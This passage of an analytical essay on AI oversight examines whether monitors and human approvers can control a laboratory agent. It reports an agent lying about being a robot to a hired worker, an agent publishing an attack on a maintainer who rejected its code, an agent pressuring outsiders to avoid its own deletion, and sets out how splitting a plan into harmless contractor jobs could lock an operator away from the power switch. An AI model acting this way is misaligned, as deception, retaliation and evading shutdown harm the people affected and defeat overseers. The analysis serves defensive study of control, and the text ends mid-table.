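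The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between opinion change and signatures was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation style, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. With only 15 combinations, the first correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5. Stronger evidence comes from the strategy of giving information about the issue, which was among the best for changing opinions but increased signatures the least of the eight. So a laboratory can't judge how well a report format protects the operator's decisions by asking how convincing the operator finds the reports.

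The effect of manipulation also varies by subject. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) covers finance, health and public policy. When the researchers told models to manipulate people, the odds that participants became more confident in a belief rose by a factor of 4.8 in finance but barely changed in health. The odds that participants made a choice involving money rose by a factor of 1.5 in finance, with no clear change in health or public policy.

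An approval decision has a right answer, and a mistake has consequences. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports a similar situation, in which people took a quiz for a reward while a persuader argued for a right or a wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than humans who were paid to persuade, and it lowered people's scores when it argued for wrong answers. Its influence weakened over repeated interactions, but the human persuaders' influence did not. This is mildly good news for an operator who reads a report every week, although the model is now old.

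None of these experiments tested an agent that argued for its own request to someone responsible for refusing bad ones. Anthropic's experiment included a bad request, but nobody argued for it. The persuasion results show that text from a model can change decisions, and the approval results show that reviewers miss obvious dangers even when nobody tries to mislead them. We can't estimate from these results how often an agent could talk a careful operator into approving a particular request.

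### The AI-box role-plays

In 2002, long before anyone ran such experiments, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, played an AI confined to a text chat. Volunteers played gatekeepers who had resolved not to release it. He reported that the first two gatekeepers let him out, and that he later won one of three further games played for money. The games persuaded many people to take seriously the idea that a text channel could be dangerous. But they are very weak evidence, because there were only five and Yudkowsky played the AI in all of them. He also did not publish the conversations, so outsiders cannot examine what happened.

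### Sealing the operator in with the agent

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an idealised agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), whose operator is confined as well, which is the option in Lampson's rule that sounds absurd. The agent's computer is in a sealed room with the operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. After m steps, the *episode* is over and the operator may leave. If the operator presses the button to open the door early, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step.

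BoMAI is *myopic*, meaning that it chooses its actions only to maximise the expected total reward for the current episode. The safety argument has three steps:

1. The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, and only after the door opens.
2. By then, the operator has already given every reward that the agent cares about.
3. Influence over the outside world therefore can't increase the agent's reward, so the agent has no reason to seek it.

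Suppose an episode has ten steps and the agent normally earns 0.8 per step, or 8 in total. If it persuades the operator to leave after the fourth step, it earns at most 4, however much the operator then does on its behalf.

This arrangement removes the agent's reason to use the channel through the operator to pursue outside goals. The channel stays open, since the operator may leave remembering anything the agent has said. The arrangement's safety doesn't depend on the operator's judgement, and Cohen and colleagues state that having a human in the loop "is not a safety measure". They include a person so that the agent can work on tasks for which nobody knows how to automate the reward.

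BoMAI acts on its beliefs about the world, which may differ from the facts the argument relies on. It learns by comparing possible models of the world with its experience. In one model, its reward is the number the operator enters, and in another, it is the number stored in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit everything the agent has seen. Under the second model, however, the agent might get more reward by tricking the operator into starting something outside that later changes the stored number.

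Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making BoMAI favour models that use little memory during an episode. A model that uses ℓ units of memory gets an initial weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = ½, using 20 more units reduces a model's initial weight by a factor of about a million. A model in which the outside world changes during the episode must keep track of that world as well as the room, so it should need more memory.

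Their theorem is that, as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI eventually uses only models that give it no reason to interfere outside. It depends on several assumptions:

- The true description of the world is among the models that BoMAI considers.
- Every sufficiently accurate model that would give the agent outside ambitions needs more memory than the true one.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.
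- No information leaves the room while the door is closed. The proposed room blocks all *known* ways for information to travel, so Lampson's doubts about complete lists apply here too.

The assumption about memory is the most open to doubt. In its favour, Cohen and colleagues found that among the better-performing programs on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory. This is weak evidence for a claim about every accurate model of the world.

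### Objections to the sealed room

The theorem establishes what happens eventually, but not when. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make plans there. This is plausible but not proved. BoMAI is also impossible to build, because it would have to simulate the entire world many times over. Cohen and colleagues offer it as a theoretical starting point for practical designs.

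Other objections concern the operator. Cohen had posted an earlier draft online for criticism under the title *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. There, the researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that such an agent produces answers that look good to a person but may not be good. Wei Dai gave the example of an operator who describes symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the right answer is yes, the agent has an incentive to say no, because the rewards end if the operator leaves for the hospital.

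Cohen's main reply is that bad answers are a safe kind of failure. If the agent has no outside ambitions, people can discover that an answer was wrong, learn from it and ask better questions. In a later episode, they could also ask the agent for the best argument against its earlier proposal.

Dai was more worried about the beliefs the operator takes out of the room. An agent that wants high rewards could persuade the operator of a worldview in which it deserves them. The operator might then spread that view, even though the agent never aimed for this. Cohen answered that an operator with odd beliefs is rarely able to cause a catastrophe, and that the setup gives the agent no incentive to make the operator able to. Dai replied that persuasive bad ideas could do lasting damage without anyone planning it. He also thought that adjusting the design after each failure would make it more likely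 that someone eventually came across a dangerous form of manipulation. No experiment bears on this disagreement, which depends on how harmful an untargeted side effect of persuasion could be.

Cohen and colleagues consider the possibility that the agent could blackmail the operator by threatening to cause damage outside unless it gets the maximum reward. They argue that the agent could carry out the threat only through the operator, who can choose not to act after leaving.

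Cohen also suggested dividing the room and putting a second operator in the other half. This person would watch the first operator for signs of manipulation and would only have the power to end the episode.

The laboratory could not use BoMAI for purchasing, because an order has to leave the room before anyone can judge whether it was a good one. The design suits an agent that gives advice, but even then it works only if the agent cares about nothing beyond the current episode, and sealing the room can't ensure that.

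### Giving the operator independent facts

If the agent's text is the problem, the laboratory can show the operator other information. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers, split into four groups of 20 that each saw a different display. The facts in the displays came from a record of what the agent had done, never from the agent's own account. Each volunteer judged six legitimate and six unsafe requests.

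| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

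For the request to send the file to the auditor, the last display stated that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, and the reviewer had to compare this with the instruction to send only totals. Most of the improvement came from providing the facts at all. The benefit of arranging them is uncertain. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 points fewer unsafe approvals, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display.

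A reviewer who misses a quarter of unsafe requests is a poor gate, especially if the agent can try again. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for alternative paths after a refusal. If a reviewer approves each unsafe request with probability 0.242, independently of the others, at least one of five gets through 75% of the time. A reviewer who remembers the earlier refusals should do better. But half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, and a reviewer who sees one unsafe request in a thousand may be much less alert.

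The operator's independent facts also have to come from a record, which may be incomplete. In a separate test, the program that traces the effects of an agent's actions detected 107 of 120 violations. When part of the record was missing, its success rate on violations spread over several steps fell from 86.2% to 63.8%. An operator who relies on such a record can't see any channel it leaves out, so independent facts can't replace complete mediation elsewhere.

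### Shorter messages and fixed forms

The laboratory could also limit the length and speed of the agent's arguments. In the debating experiments, models normally replied almost instantly with about 294 words. Hackenburg and colleagues then limited one model to about 51 words per reply and made it wait about 92 seconds, to match the human debaters. Its effect on opinions fell by about 30%, from roughly 14 points to roughly 10, level with the coached debaters.

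Banning conversation helps to a similar degree. In the 2025 experiments, talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%, so a single message kept about two-thirds or more of the effect. The laboratory's weekly report is already a single message, so the laboratory already has this benefit but is still exposed to the remaining effect.

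A form with only numbers and fixed choices should be less persuasive than 51 words of free text, though none of these experiments tested such a form. It would also remove most of the room for hidden messages. But the agent would still decide what to enter in any urgency field, and it couldn't use the form to report a danger that nobody foresaw.

### A second approver

Two approvers are better than one only if they make different mistakes. Anthropic ran its automated check on the same 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers saw, which makes it possible to compare their mistakes:

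| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 |

The check alone stopped 89.0% of the commands, and adding the human testers' reviews would have raised this to 89.6%. The testers caught 13.6% of all the commands but only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 that the check missed.

Two people who read the same misleading summary are likely to make the same mistake. The laboratory could instead ask for two approvals on different evidence. One approver, D₁, reads everything, including the agent's text. The other, D₂, sees only the request and the independent facts. The order goes ahead only if both agree:

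D₁(r, f, m) and D₂(r, f).

The agent's text can still lead the first approver to refuse, for example by giving a warning, but it can't lead to an approval that D₂ would not have given anyway. This restores the part of the condition that matters most for safety, as long as the two approvers don't talk to each other and the agent has no influence over f.

Requiring two approvals leads to more refusals. With the best of the four displays, reviewers accepted 85.8% of legitimate requests. If each approver does the same and their errors are independent, both will accept only about 74%. The second approver will also refuse requests justified only by the agent's text, such as one to replace a freezer whose temperature record still looks normal.

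### Delay

Persuasion fades, so the laboratory might ask the operator to wait before deciding. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the initial effect of a conversation with GPT-4o on people's opinions remained after one month. They did not measure how much remained after a day or a week, which would be more practical waiting times. The agent also sends a new report every Friday, so the effect never has a month to fade between reports.

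Waiting is more useful if someone spends the time checking the agent's statements against other sources. It doesn't help if the operator would have clicked "approve" without reading, and it can cause harm when the freezer really is failing.

The effect of requiring approval also depends on what happens while the operator decides. An order isn't sent until the operator approves it, so delay is the cautious outcome. But the agent keeps running until the operator shuts it down, so an operator who puts off that decision for a week in effect lets it run for another week. The laboratory could reverse this default by having the agent's permission to run expire every Friday unless the operator renews it. An agent that wanted to continue would then have to get the operator to renew its permission, rather than just keep the operator from deciding to shut it down. The laboratory would also need someone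 to renew the permission when the operator is on holiday.

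## Can a monitor cover people outside the organisation?

The operator works for the laboratory, which can train them, test them and choose what they see. But an agent also acts through people who have no part in overseeing it, such as workers it hires, suppliers, users who pass on its text and readers of what it publishes. Software can check what the agent sends these people, but not what they do next.

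| Person | Last step that software can intercept | First step that it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Hired worker | The job description, a later message or the payment | The worker does the job |
| Supplier | The order and its note, the payment or a cancellation | A clerk decides how to treat an unusual request |
| User who passes text on | The answer, before the user reads it | The user repeats it to someone else |
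| Reader | The command that publishes the post | Somebody reads the post and reacts |

In Basin and colleagues' terms, the steps in the middle column are controllable. Those in the right column are at best observable, for instance if a courier confirms a delivery, and most are unobserved. Blocking payment may not prevent the work, because clients often pay after it is done.

### The GPT-4 test of 2023

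The best-known early case comes from safety tests of OpenAI's GPT-4. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* reports that the researchers told the model to hire a person to open an account with a service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors. They gave it a login for TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and a debit card with $250. People often retell the case as if the model had thought of hiring someone itself.

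The model wrote the job description, offered $20 and picked a worker. A researcher carried out the model's browsing commands by hand and, when the model got stuck, replaced one step of its reasoning with a hint to ask the worker for more help. The worker then asked whether the client was a robot. The model reasoned that it should make up an excuse, and claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker solved the puzzle, but the answer came too late to use, and the researcher ended the test.

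The lie therefore came from the model, but people chose the goal and the method. Every message also went through a researcher who could have refused to send it. The lie was in the text of a message, so a rule against denying that the client is an AI would have caught it.

### An agent that runs a shop

By 2026, agents were hiring people with much less help. Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in real businesses, leased a shop in San Francisco and told an agent called Luna to make a profit. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna had $100,000 and a company card, chose the stock, commissioned a muralist and hired the staff. The founders told Good Morning America that they watched the hiring without intervening. Luna told applicants it was an AI when they asked, but did not always mention it first. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Andon Market opens in San Francisco*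 reports that it did the same with suppliers.

People kept control of several steps. Andon Labs signed the lease, and its staff still approve significant purchases, according to Moneywise. The company also legally employs the shop's two full-time workers and guarantees their pay (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). When one worker performed poorly, Luna gave warnings and arranged training for months. It recommended dismissal only after people reminded it of its own rules, and Andon Labs staff reviewed and carried out the recommendation.

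An employment contract can therefore serve as a checkpoint. Luna could interview candidates, but a company had to be the employer, and the company could insist on a review. Hiring a contractor for a one-off job usually involves no such step.

### Marketplaces for hired humans

RentAHuman, which launched in February 2026, is a marketplace where agents can post jobs and pay people through a software interface. It advertises more than 787,000 profiles but gives no count of completed jobs. Profiles are poor evidence of use because they take little effort to create. In JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a lawyer describes signing up mostly out of curiosity.

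In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined the 303 listings that were public on 20 February. Ninety-nine of them came through interfaces meant for software. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no worker hired. Workers had filled at most a few per cent of the 12,049 places on offer.

A person can use a software interface too, so the 99 listings did not necessarily come from agents acting alone, but some patterns suggest automation. One account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart. Another system posted seven listings asking workers to phone an organisation and send the answers to an address where software would collect them.

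The market still looked thin three months later. For *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) collected 981 listings on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. Requesters had already cancelled 531 of them. Two rival marketplaces were nearly empty. Removing advertisements and similar posts left 779 listings, of which 72 had a label identifying the requester as an agent or bot. Those 72 came from only 20 displayed names.

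Both studies counted listings, so neither measures how much work people did. A WIRED reporter offered himself for hire on the site at $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents*. No agent approached him. He applied for a $110 job delivering flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic on behalf of a startup, and when he hesitated, the startup's agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours. Wilkins, in *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human Feel Like…*, suspects such cases are mostly publicity stunts.

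According to the founder's profile on Y Combinator's website, monthly revenue reached $20,000 within two weeks of launch. Even if accurate, that figure doesn't show how many jobs agents bought. The evidence so far shows that agents can hire people this way, and a few probably do, usually for a company or developer who connected them to the site.

### The attack on a software maintainer

An agent can publish without hiring a worker. In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). The post was about 1,100 words long.

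The person who ran the agent later came forward anonymously. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on Shambaugh's blog, The Shamblog, reproduces their account. They had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work. When it reported comments on its code, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They said they neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication. The agent's instruction file contained instructions to have strong opinions and not to "stand down", but none to attack anyone.

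Nobody has verified this account. Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that its operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. Some of the evidence for the first possibility, given in an earlier post on The Shamblog, is that the agent published the attack eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity. There is good reason for caution, because people had been passing off their own posts as the work of agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

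The agent published the attack with an ordinary command, and software could have held the post until the operator had read it. The operator ran the agent in an isolated virtual machine, but to protect their own data. That isolation doesn't protect a stranger if the policy lets the agent publish anything. Taking the post down later would not have reached people who had already read it, and the operator left the agent running for six more days.

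A reporter at the news site Ars Technica then used an AI tool while covering the attack and published quotations from Shambaugh that the tool had made up. The site withdrew the article and the reporter apologised. The provider could have checked the tool's answer before the reporter saw it, but after that only the reporter and the editors could have kept it out of the article.

Another agent tried to put pressure on outsiders later in the year. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) describes an experiment by the mathematician Hannah Fry and the engineer Brendan Maginnis, who gave an agent called Cass email, social media and a payment card. They told Cass they would delete it unless its online shop sold a mug by 9 a.m. Cass decided whom to contact. It wrote to a newspaper's technology editor about the deadline and pitched the mugs to the Science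 Museum in London, but sold nothing.

### One task, three contractors

All these messages at least had content that a monitor could object to. A task split among several people may not. Suppose the laboratory requires that the operator can always cut the server's power by hand. The power switch is in the corridor outside the locked server room, and the operator has a key to the room. The agent hires three contractors:

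- A locksmith replaces the lock on the server room and leaves the new keys in an envelope at reception.
- An electrician moves the power switch from the corridor into the server room.
- A courier takes an envelope from reception to a storage company.

Each request is harmless alone, and so is every pair:

| Jobs done | Can the operator still cut the power? |
|---|---|
| Locksmith and electrician | Yes, with the new keys at reception |
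| Locksmith and courier | Yes, with the switch in the corridor |
| Electrician and courier | Yes, with the old key |
| All three | No |

A monitor that judges each request separately will approve all three of these jobs if it would approve each one by itself. A more intelligent monitor has the same problem, because no single request is harmful. The laboratory could ban locksmiths, but then it couldn't have its locks replaced.

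The rule is a safety property, so a monitor with a memory could enforce it by refusing whichever job comes third. To do so, it would need four things:

1. A single record of the agent's requests, including those made by phone, from other accounts or through other agents.
2. Enough detail to connect them. The courier's instructions mention an envelope but not the keys inside it.
3. A description of what each job changes in the building.
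4. A rule about the result, in this case that the operator can reach the switch.

Searching for dangerous combinations without the fourth item takes many checks. If the agent makes 200 requests a month, there are 1,313,400 possible groups of three, and a checker that wrongly flags one in 10,000 would raise about 131 false alarms a month. A checker could instead keep track of how the operator can reach the switch and test each new request against that, which takes 200 checks a month but protects only the results that somebody thought to list.

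Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple screening rules on 303 RentAHuman listings. The rules flagged 52 listings, and human coders had judged 51 of those security-relevant. The rules would probably do worse on new listings, because the researchers wrote them after labelling these 303. The rules also examine one listing at a time, and Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge that requesters could evade them by rewording or splitting jobs.

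A marketplace could compare all the jobs that one client posts there. But if the agent finds each contractor on a different site, no marketplace has the full record. The laboratory has it, provided every request leaves through its own gate, so it is better placed than any outsider to judge the requests together.

### What institutions can check

Marketplaces could start by checking who the requester is. At present, workers face most of the checks. Requesters asked for proof of the worker's identity in 30.9% of YeckehZaare's 779 listings, while the labels describing requesters come from users or the platform. In February, 300 of the 303 listings labelled the requester "human", including all 99 that came through software interfaces.

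A verified client is easier to hold responsible, and a marketplace could link that client's jobs even if they came from several accounts. Shambaugh wants rules that would make agents traceable to their owners for the same reason. But an identity check doesn't show whether the named person knows what the agent is doing. When Fry asked Cass to report a pothole, the agent also wrote to her member of parliament and signed the letter with her real name, which would have passed an identity check.

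Payment limits catch large purchases and unusual totals. They would have little effect on small jobs, because the median price on RentAHuman in February was $25 per worker, and Rathbun's blog post involved no payment. Some marketplaces hold the client's money until the client approves the work. This protects the client against bad work but doesn't prevent the work itself, since the locksmith has already changed the lock by the time the client reviews the job.

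Liability instead gives someone a reason to supervise the agent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines how criminal law would apply if an agent split a crime into lawful errands for people who knew nothing of the plan. English law already has a doctrine for such people, who are called innocent agents. In an old case, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple. She didn't know it was poisoned and gave it to their child, who died. The court convicted only the husband of murder.

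The doctrine moves responsibility up to whoever planned the crime. If an AI agent planned it, Krook argues, there may be nobody to convict, because the user asked for something legal, the developer didn't foresee the crime, and the agent isn't a legal person. He proposes strict liability, which requires no proof of intent, for users and hired workers where the risk is common knowledge. This would encourage users to supervise their agents, but it seems harsh on a courier with one envelope, who knows less than anyone else involved. Liability also depends on finding the responsible person, and Rathbun's operator is still anonymous.

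Disclosing that the client is an AI would be the easiest of these measures for a monitor to enforce. The monitor could add a sentence to every outgoing message, as Ligatti and colleagues' edit automata insert actions. Hunton's *Illinois Enacts AI Interview Law Amid an International Trend Toward Regulation* describes one existing disclosure rule for hiring, an Illinois law that requires employers to tell applicants that they use AI in interviews, explain how it works and get consent. Disclosure would have answered the TaskRabbit worker's question before the worker asked it, and it lets people refuse or ask for a human contact. But it wouldn't help the locksmith find out that a courier was coming for the keys.

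### People already take unreviewed instructions

One could object that this asks too much, because employees and contractors follow instructions every day that no monitor reviews. Society relies instead on contracts, courts, reputation and the good sense of whoever does the work. Human clients also request plenty of harmful work. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research in which about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for human clients, involved abuse such as creating fake accounts. Their own rules flagged 17% of listings on RentAHuman. The two figures come from different methods, but they provide no evidence that agents have made such markets worse.

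The objection is right that nobody should expect complete mediation of what outsiders do, but it is less convincing as a reason to leave agents' requests unchecked. Those older safeguards depend on somebody having chosen the instruction and being able to answer for it, and in the matplotlib case the operator says nobody chose it. A human manager who wanted to lock the operator out would also have to risk arranging it in person, or tell an accomplice enough that the accomplice could refuse. An agent can split the plan into three requests that seem unrelated and send them within a minute, so that a contractor who would have refused the whole plan never learns of it.

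The laboratory can restore some of the ordinary protection by giving every contractor the name and phone number of an employee responsible for the job. The locksmith would hand the new keys to that employee instead of leaving them at reception. This works only if the employee knows about the job independently of the agent, and it takes some staff time for each contractor. The laboratory could reasonably require this step for work on the building and skip it for a delivery of pipette tips.

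## Can a monitor judge what a permitted action goes on to cause?

An employee who meets the locksmith can stop the job before it locks anyone out. Other effects happen too late or too far away for anyone at the laboratory to stop. When the agent's bulk order empties the supplier's stock, the monitor has correctly applied the policy to the order. The clinic still runs short, which the monitor couldn't predict without information about the supplier's warehouse.

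A monitor placed between an agent and a supplier can see the agent's orders. To foresee that an order will cause a shortage, it would also need to know how much stock the supplier has, who else depends on it and when more will arrive, and adding gates doesn't provide that information.

### Programs and settings that act later

Suppose the agent writes a script that runs every night and orders two boxes of gloves if the stock record shows fewer than ten. The monitor reads the script and correctly approves it. A month later, an employee changes the record to count cartons of ten boxes. The shelf holds 30 boxes, so the record now shows 3, and the script orders two boxes every night until the shelf holds 100. The monitor could not have found this fault by reading the script more carefully, because the change came later.

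If the script uses the laboratory's own login, its orders may bypass the monitor, because the agent is no longer placing them. Under Lampson's transitivity rule, anything the agent leaves running should keep the agent's restrictions. The script's orders then go through the monitor each night, and it can judge each one by that day's facts. An expiry date also helps, because someone has to review the script before it can continue.

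Settings are harder to deal with. Suppose the agent saves money by cutting the time the server keeps its backups from 90 days to 7. Nothing goes wrong until six weeks later, when a researcher needs a file that a colleague deleted a month earlier. The backup program has already removed its copy, as the setting required, and nobody would think of putting that program behind the agent's monitor. The laboratory therefore has to treat the change of setting itself as a serious action, although it looks like one line in a file.

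Keeping a copy of the old setting doesn't solve this. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions by how reversible they are. Under its rules, a saved copy of a file can justify treating an edit to that file as reversible, but the copy doesn't cover any automatic process that the edit triggers. The laboratory can restore the "90 days" setting in a second, but that won't recover the deleted backups.

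### Forecasts that change what they forecast

An agent's output can also change the data that it or another system later receives. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a customer a high interest rate because it predicts a high risk of default. The high rate makes default more likely, so the prediction helps cause the outcome.

Ordinary machine learning looks for the model with the smallest average error on a fixed population. Perdomo and colleagues let the population depend on the model. Let θ stand for the model's settings, D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results when people act on that model's predictions, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the model's error on a case Z. The **performative risk** is

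PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ).

It is the model's average error in the world it helps to create. Changing θ changes both the forecasts and the cases used to judge them.

Their example of a biased coin shows what can follow. A feature X is either +1 or −1. The model forecasts a probability of heads of ½ + θX, while the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, so ε measures how strongly the forecast moves the coin. Take μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2. For cases with X = +1, three choices of θ give these results:

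| Model | θ | Forecast of heads | Actual frequency of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 0.200 | 70.0% | 74.0% | 0.194 |
| Stays the same when retrained | 0.250 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.188 |
| Has the lowest performative risk | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

Retraining on the latest data moves the first model towards the second, through θ = 0.24, 0.248 and so on. Perdomo and colleagues call the end point *performatively stable*. They prove that repeated retraining reaches such a point if the error function is well behaved and small changes to the model cause only small changes in the population. The third model's forecasts are exaggerated, but it has the smallest error because the exaggeration makes the coin more predictable.

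Suppose the agent's weekly report forecasts which reagents will become scarce. Staff respond by ordering extra of those reagents, which makes them scarce. Every report passes the monitor, and an auditor who later checks the forecasts finds that they came true. Accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the forecasts are harmless. The laboratory could learn more by withholding the forecasts for a random selection of reagents and comparing how often those and the others run out. That would measure the forecasts' influence, but only after it had happened.

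*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes its aim as finding models that work well on the distribution they induce. That is a sensible aim for a forecaster, but the laboratory can't use it to judge whether the changes a model causes are good for the clinic.

### Learners that gain by changing their data

A system may influence its data by accident. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked when a learning system would come to exploit that influence. They use *auto-induced distributional shift* to mean a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. For example, a news recommender can get more clicks by predicting its readers better or by making them easier to predict.

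Krueger and colleagues built two very simple tests, each with an intended way to do well and an unintended one. In one, a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more now but lowers the reward at the next step by a whole point. They set the program to maximize only its present reward, so it should always defect. If it cooperates, it is acting on the future effect that they meant it to ignore.

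Basic learning algorithms almost always passed. Many failed once the researchers added *population-based training*, even though the reward stayed the same. This method runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. A learner that happened to cooperate had created better conditions for itself by the time of the comparison, so the method copied it. Failure was more common with larger populations and more frequent comparisons.

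Another common algorithm, Q-learning, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs without such an outer procedure. It repeated its moves so often that when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated on the previous move too, and so received a good reward.

This matters for Cohen and colleagues' sealed room, whose safety argument needs an agent that optimises only for the current episode. Limiting the reward to that episode is apparently not enough, because the training procedure can still select for longer-term behaviour.

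Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service. Whenever the recommender showed a type of user an article in the top position, that type became more interested in the article's topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster and users' interests changed faster and further. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained this way caused more change than ordinarily trained ones with the same accuracy. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps.

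The simulation had the drift built in, so the experiment can't show how much real news services change their readers. It does show that the training method can increase the drift even when the task and the measure of success stay the same. A monitor that examined one recommendation at a time would have found nothing to object to, since each was an article the user might like.

They also tried a remedy, *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from its investment. In the simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen with the basic algorithms, though with ten learners and very frequent comparisons, up to 20% of moves were still cooperative. It did not work well in the news simulation.

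### Numbers that carry a preference

The output of one model often becomes training data for another. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pass on a trait through data that has nothing to do with the trait, which they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with openly available models. It has four steps:

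1. The researchers tell a *teacher* model that it loves a certain animal, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. A filter throws out every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, until 10,000 examples remain.
3. A *student* model trains on those numbers without ever seeing the instruction about the animal.
4. The researchers ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each, and count the answers that name the animal.

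For wolves, the student named the animal in 8.9% of answers before training. The best result with the model's standard opening text was 50.4%.

The filter is a monitor with complete mediation over the training data. It checks every character and enforces its rule perfectly, but the preference still gets through. Unlike the prisoners' hidden messages, this requires no key or plan from either model. The teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it picks, and training the student to pick the same numbers can also change its other answers. Nief and colleagues cite earlier work in which the effect disappeared after researchers excluded the digits on which teacher and student would have differed.

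The effect is also sensitive to how the students are trained. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and learns a small addition to them, whose size depends on a number called the rank. For wolves, the share of answers was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. When they trained all of the model's weights instead, the effect disappeared.

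It also depended on the opening text that tells the model who it is. At rank 32, the shares of answers naming a wolf were:

| Opening text in training | Tested as "Qwen" | Tested as "ChatGPT" | Tested with no opening text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
| None | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

In each column, the highest share comes from the student whose training text matched the test. The student in the middle row goes from 0.7% to 95.7% across the tests. A test with the wrong opening text could therefore miss a strong preference.

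Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to transmit behaviour. Their conclusion is well supported for the small open models they tested, one family of which showed no effect. It is less certain for the commercial models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works. The animal experiments also involve harmless preferences, such as a fondness for wolves, so they don't show how easily a more consequential trait would transfer.

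The laboratory might want to train next year's purchasing agent on this year's orders. It could inspect every order and still pass on a habit, such as favouring one supplier, that can't be seen in any single order. It could test the new agent for habits it already suspects, using the same opening text as in daily work. Leaving the old agent's orders out of the training data would keep the new agent from learning habits from them, but the laboratory would lose its most relevant examples.

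### Penalties for changing the world

One proposed remedy avoids listing every bad consequence and instead discourages the agent from changing the world more than its task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, study agents that learn from a numerical reward. At each step the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁).

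Here r is the reward for the task when the agent takes action aₜ in state sₜ. The action results in state sₜ₊₁, and s′ₜ₊₁ is a *baseline*, a state that counts as undisturbed. The function d measures the distance between the two states, and β sets how much that distance matters.

Suppose five samples are in a failing freezer and will spoil overnight, and a colleague will use up three other samples in the afternoon. The agent's task is to move the five to a working freezer, and it earns its reward as soon as it has done so. Let d count the samples that end up in a different condition (intact, spoiled or used) from the baseline, and let β = 1. For simplicity, the first two baselines apply once, at the end of the night. The total penalties are:

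| What the agent does | Baseline: the state in the morning | Baseline: the agent idle throughout | Baseline: the agent idle for one step |
|---|---|---|---|
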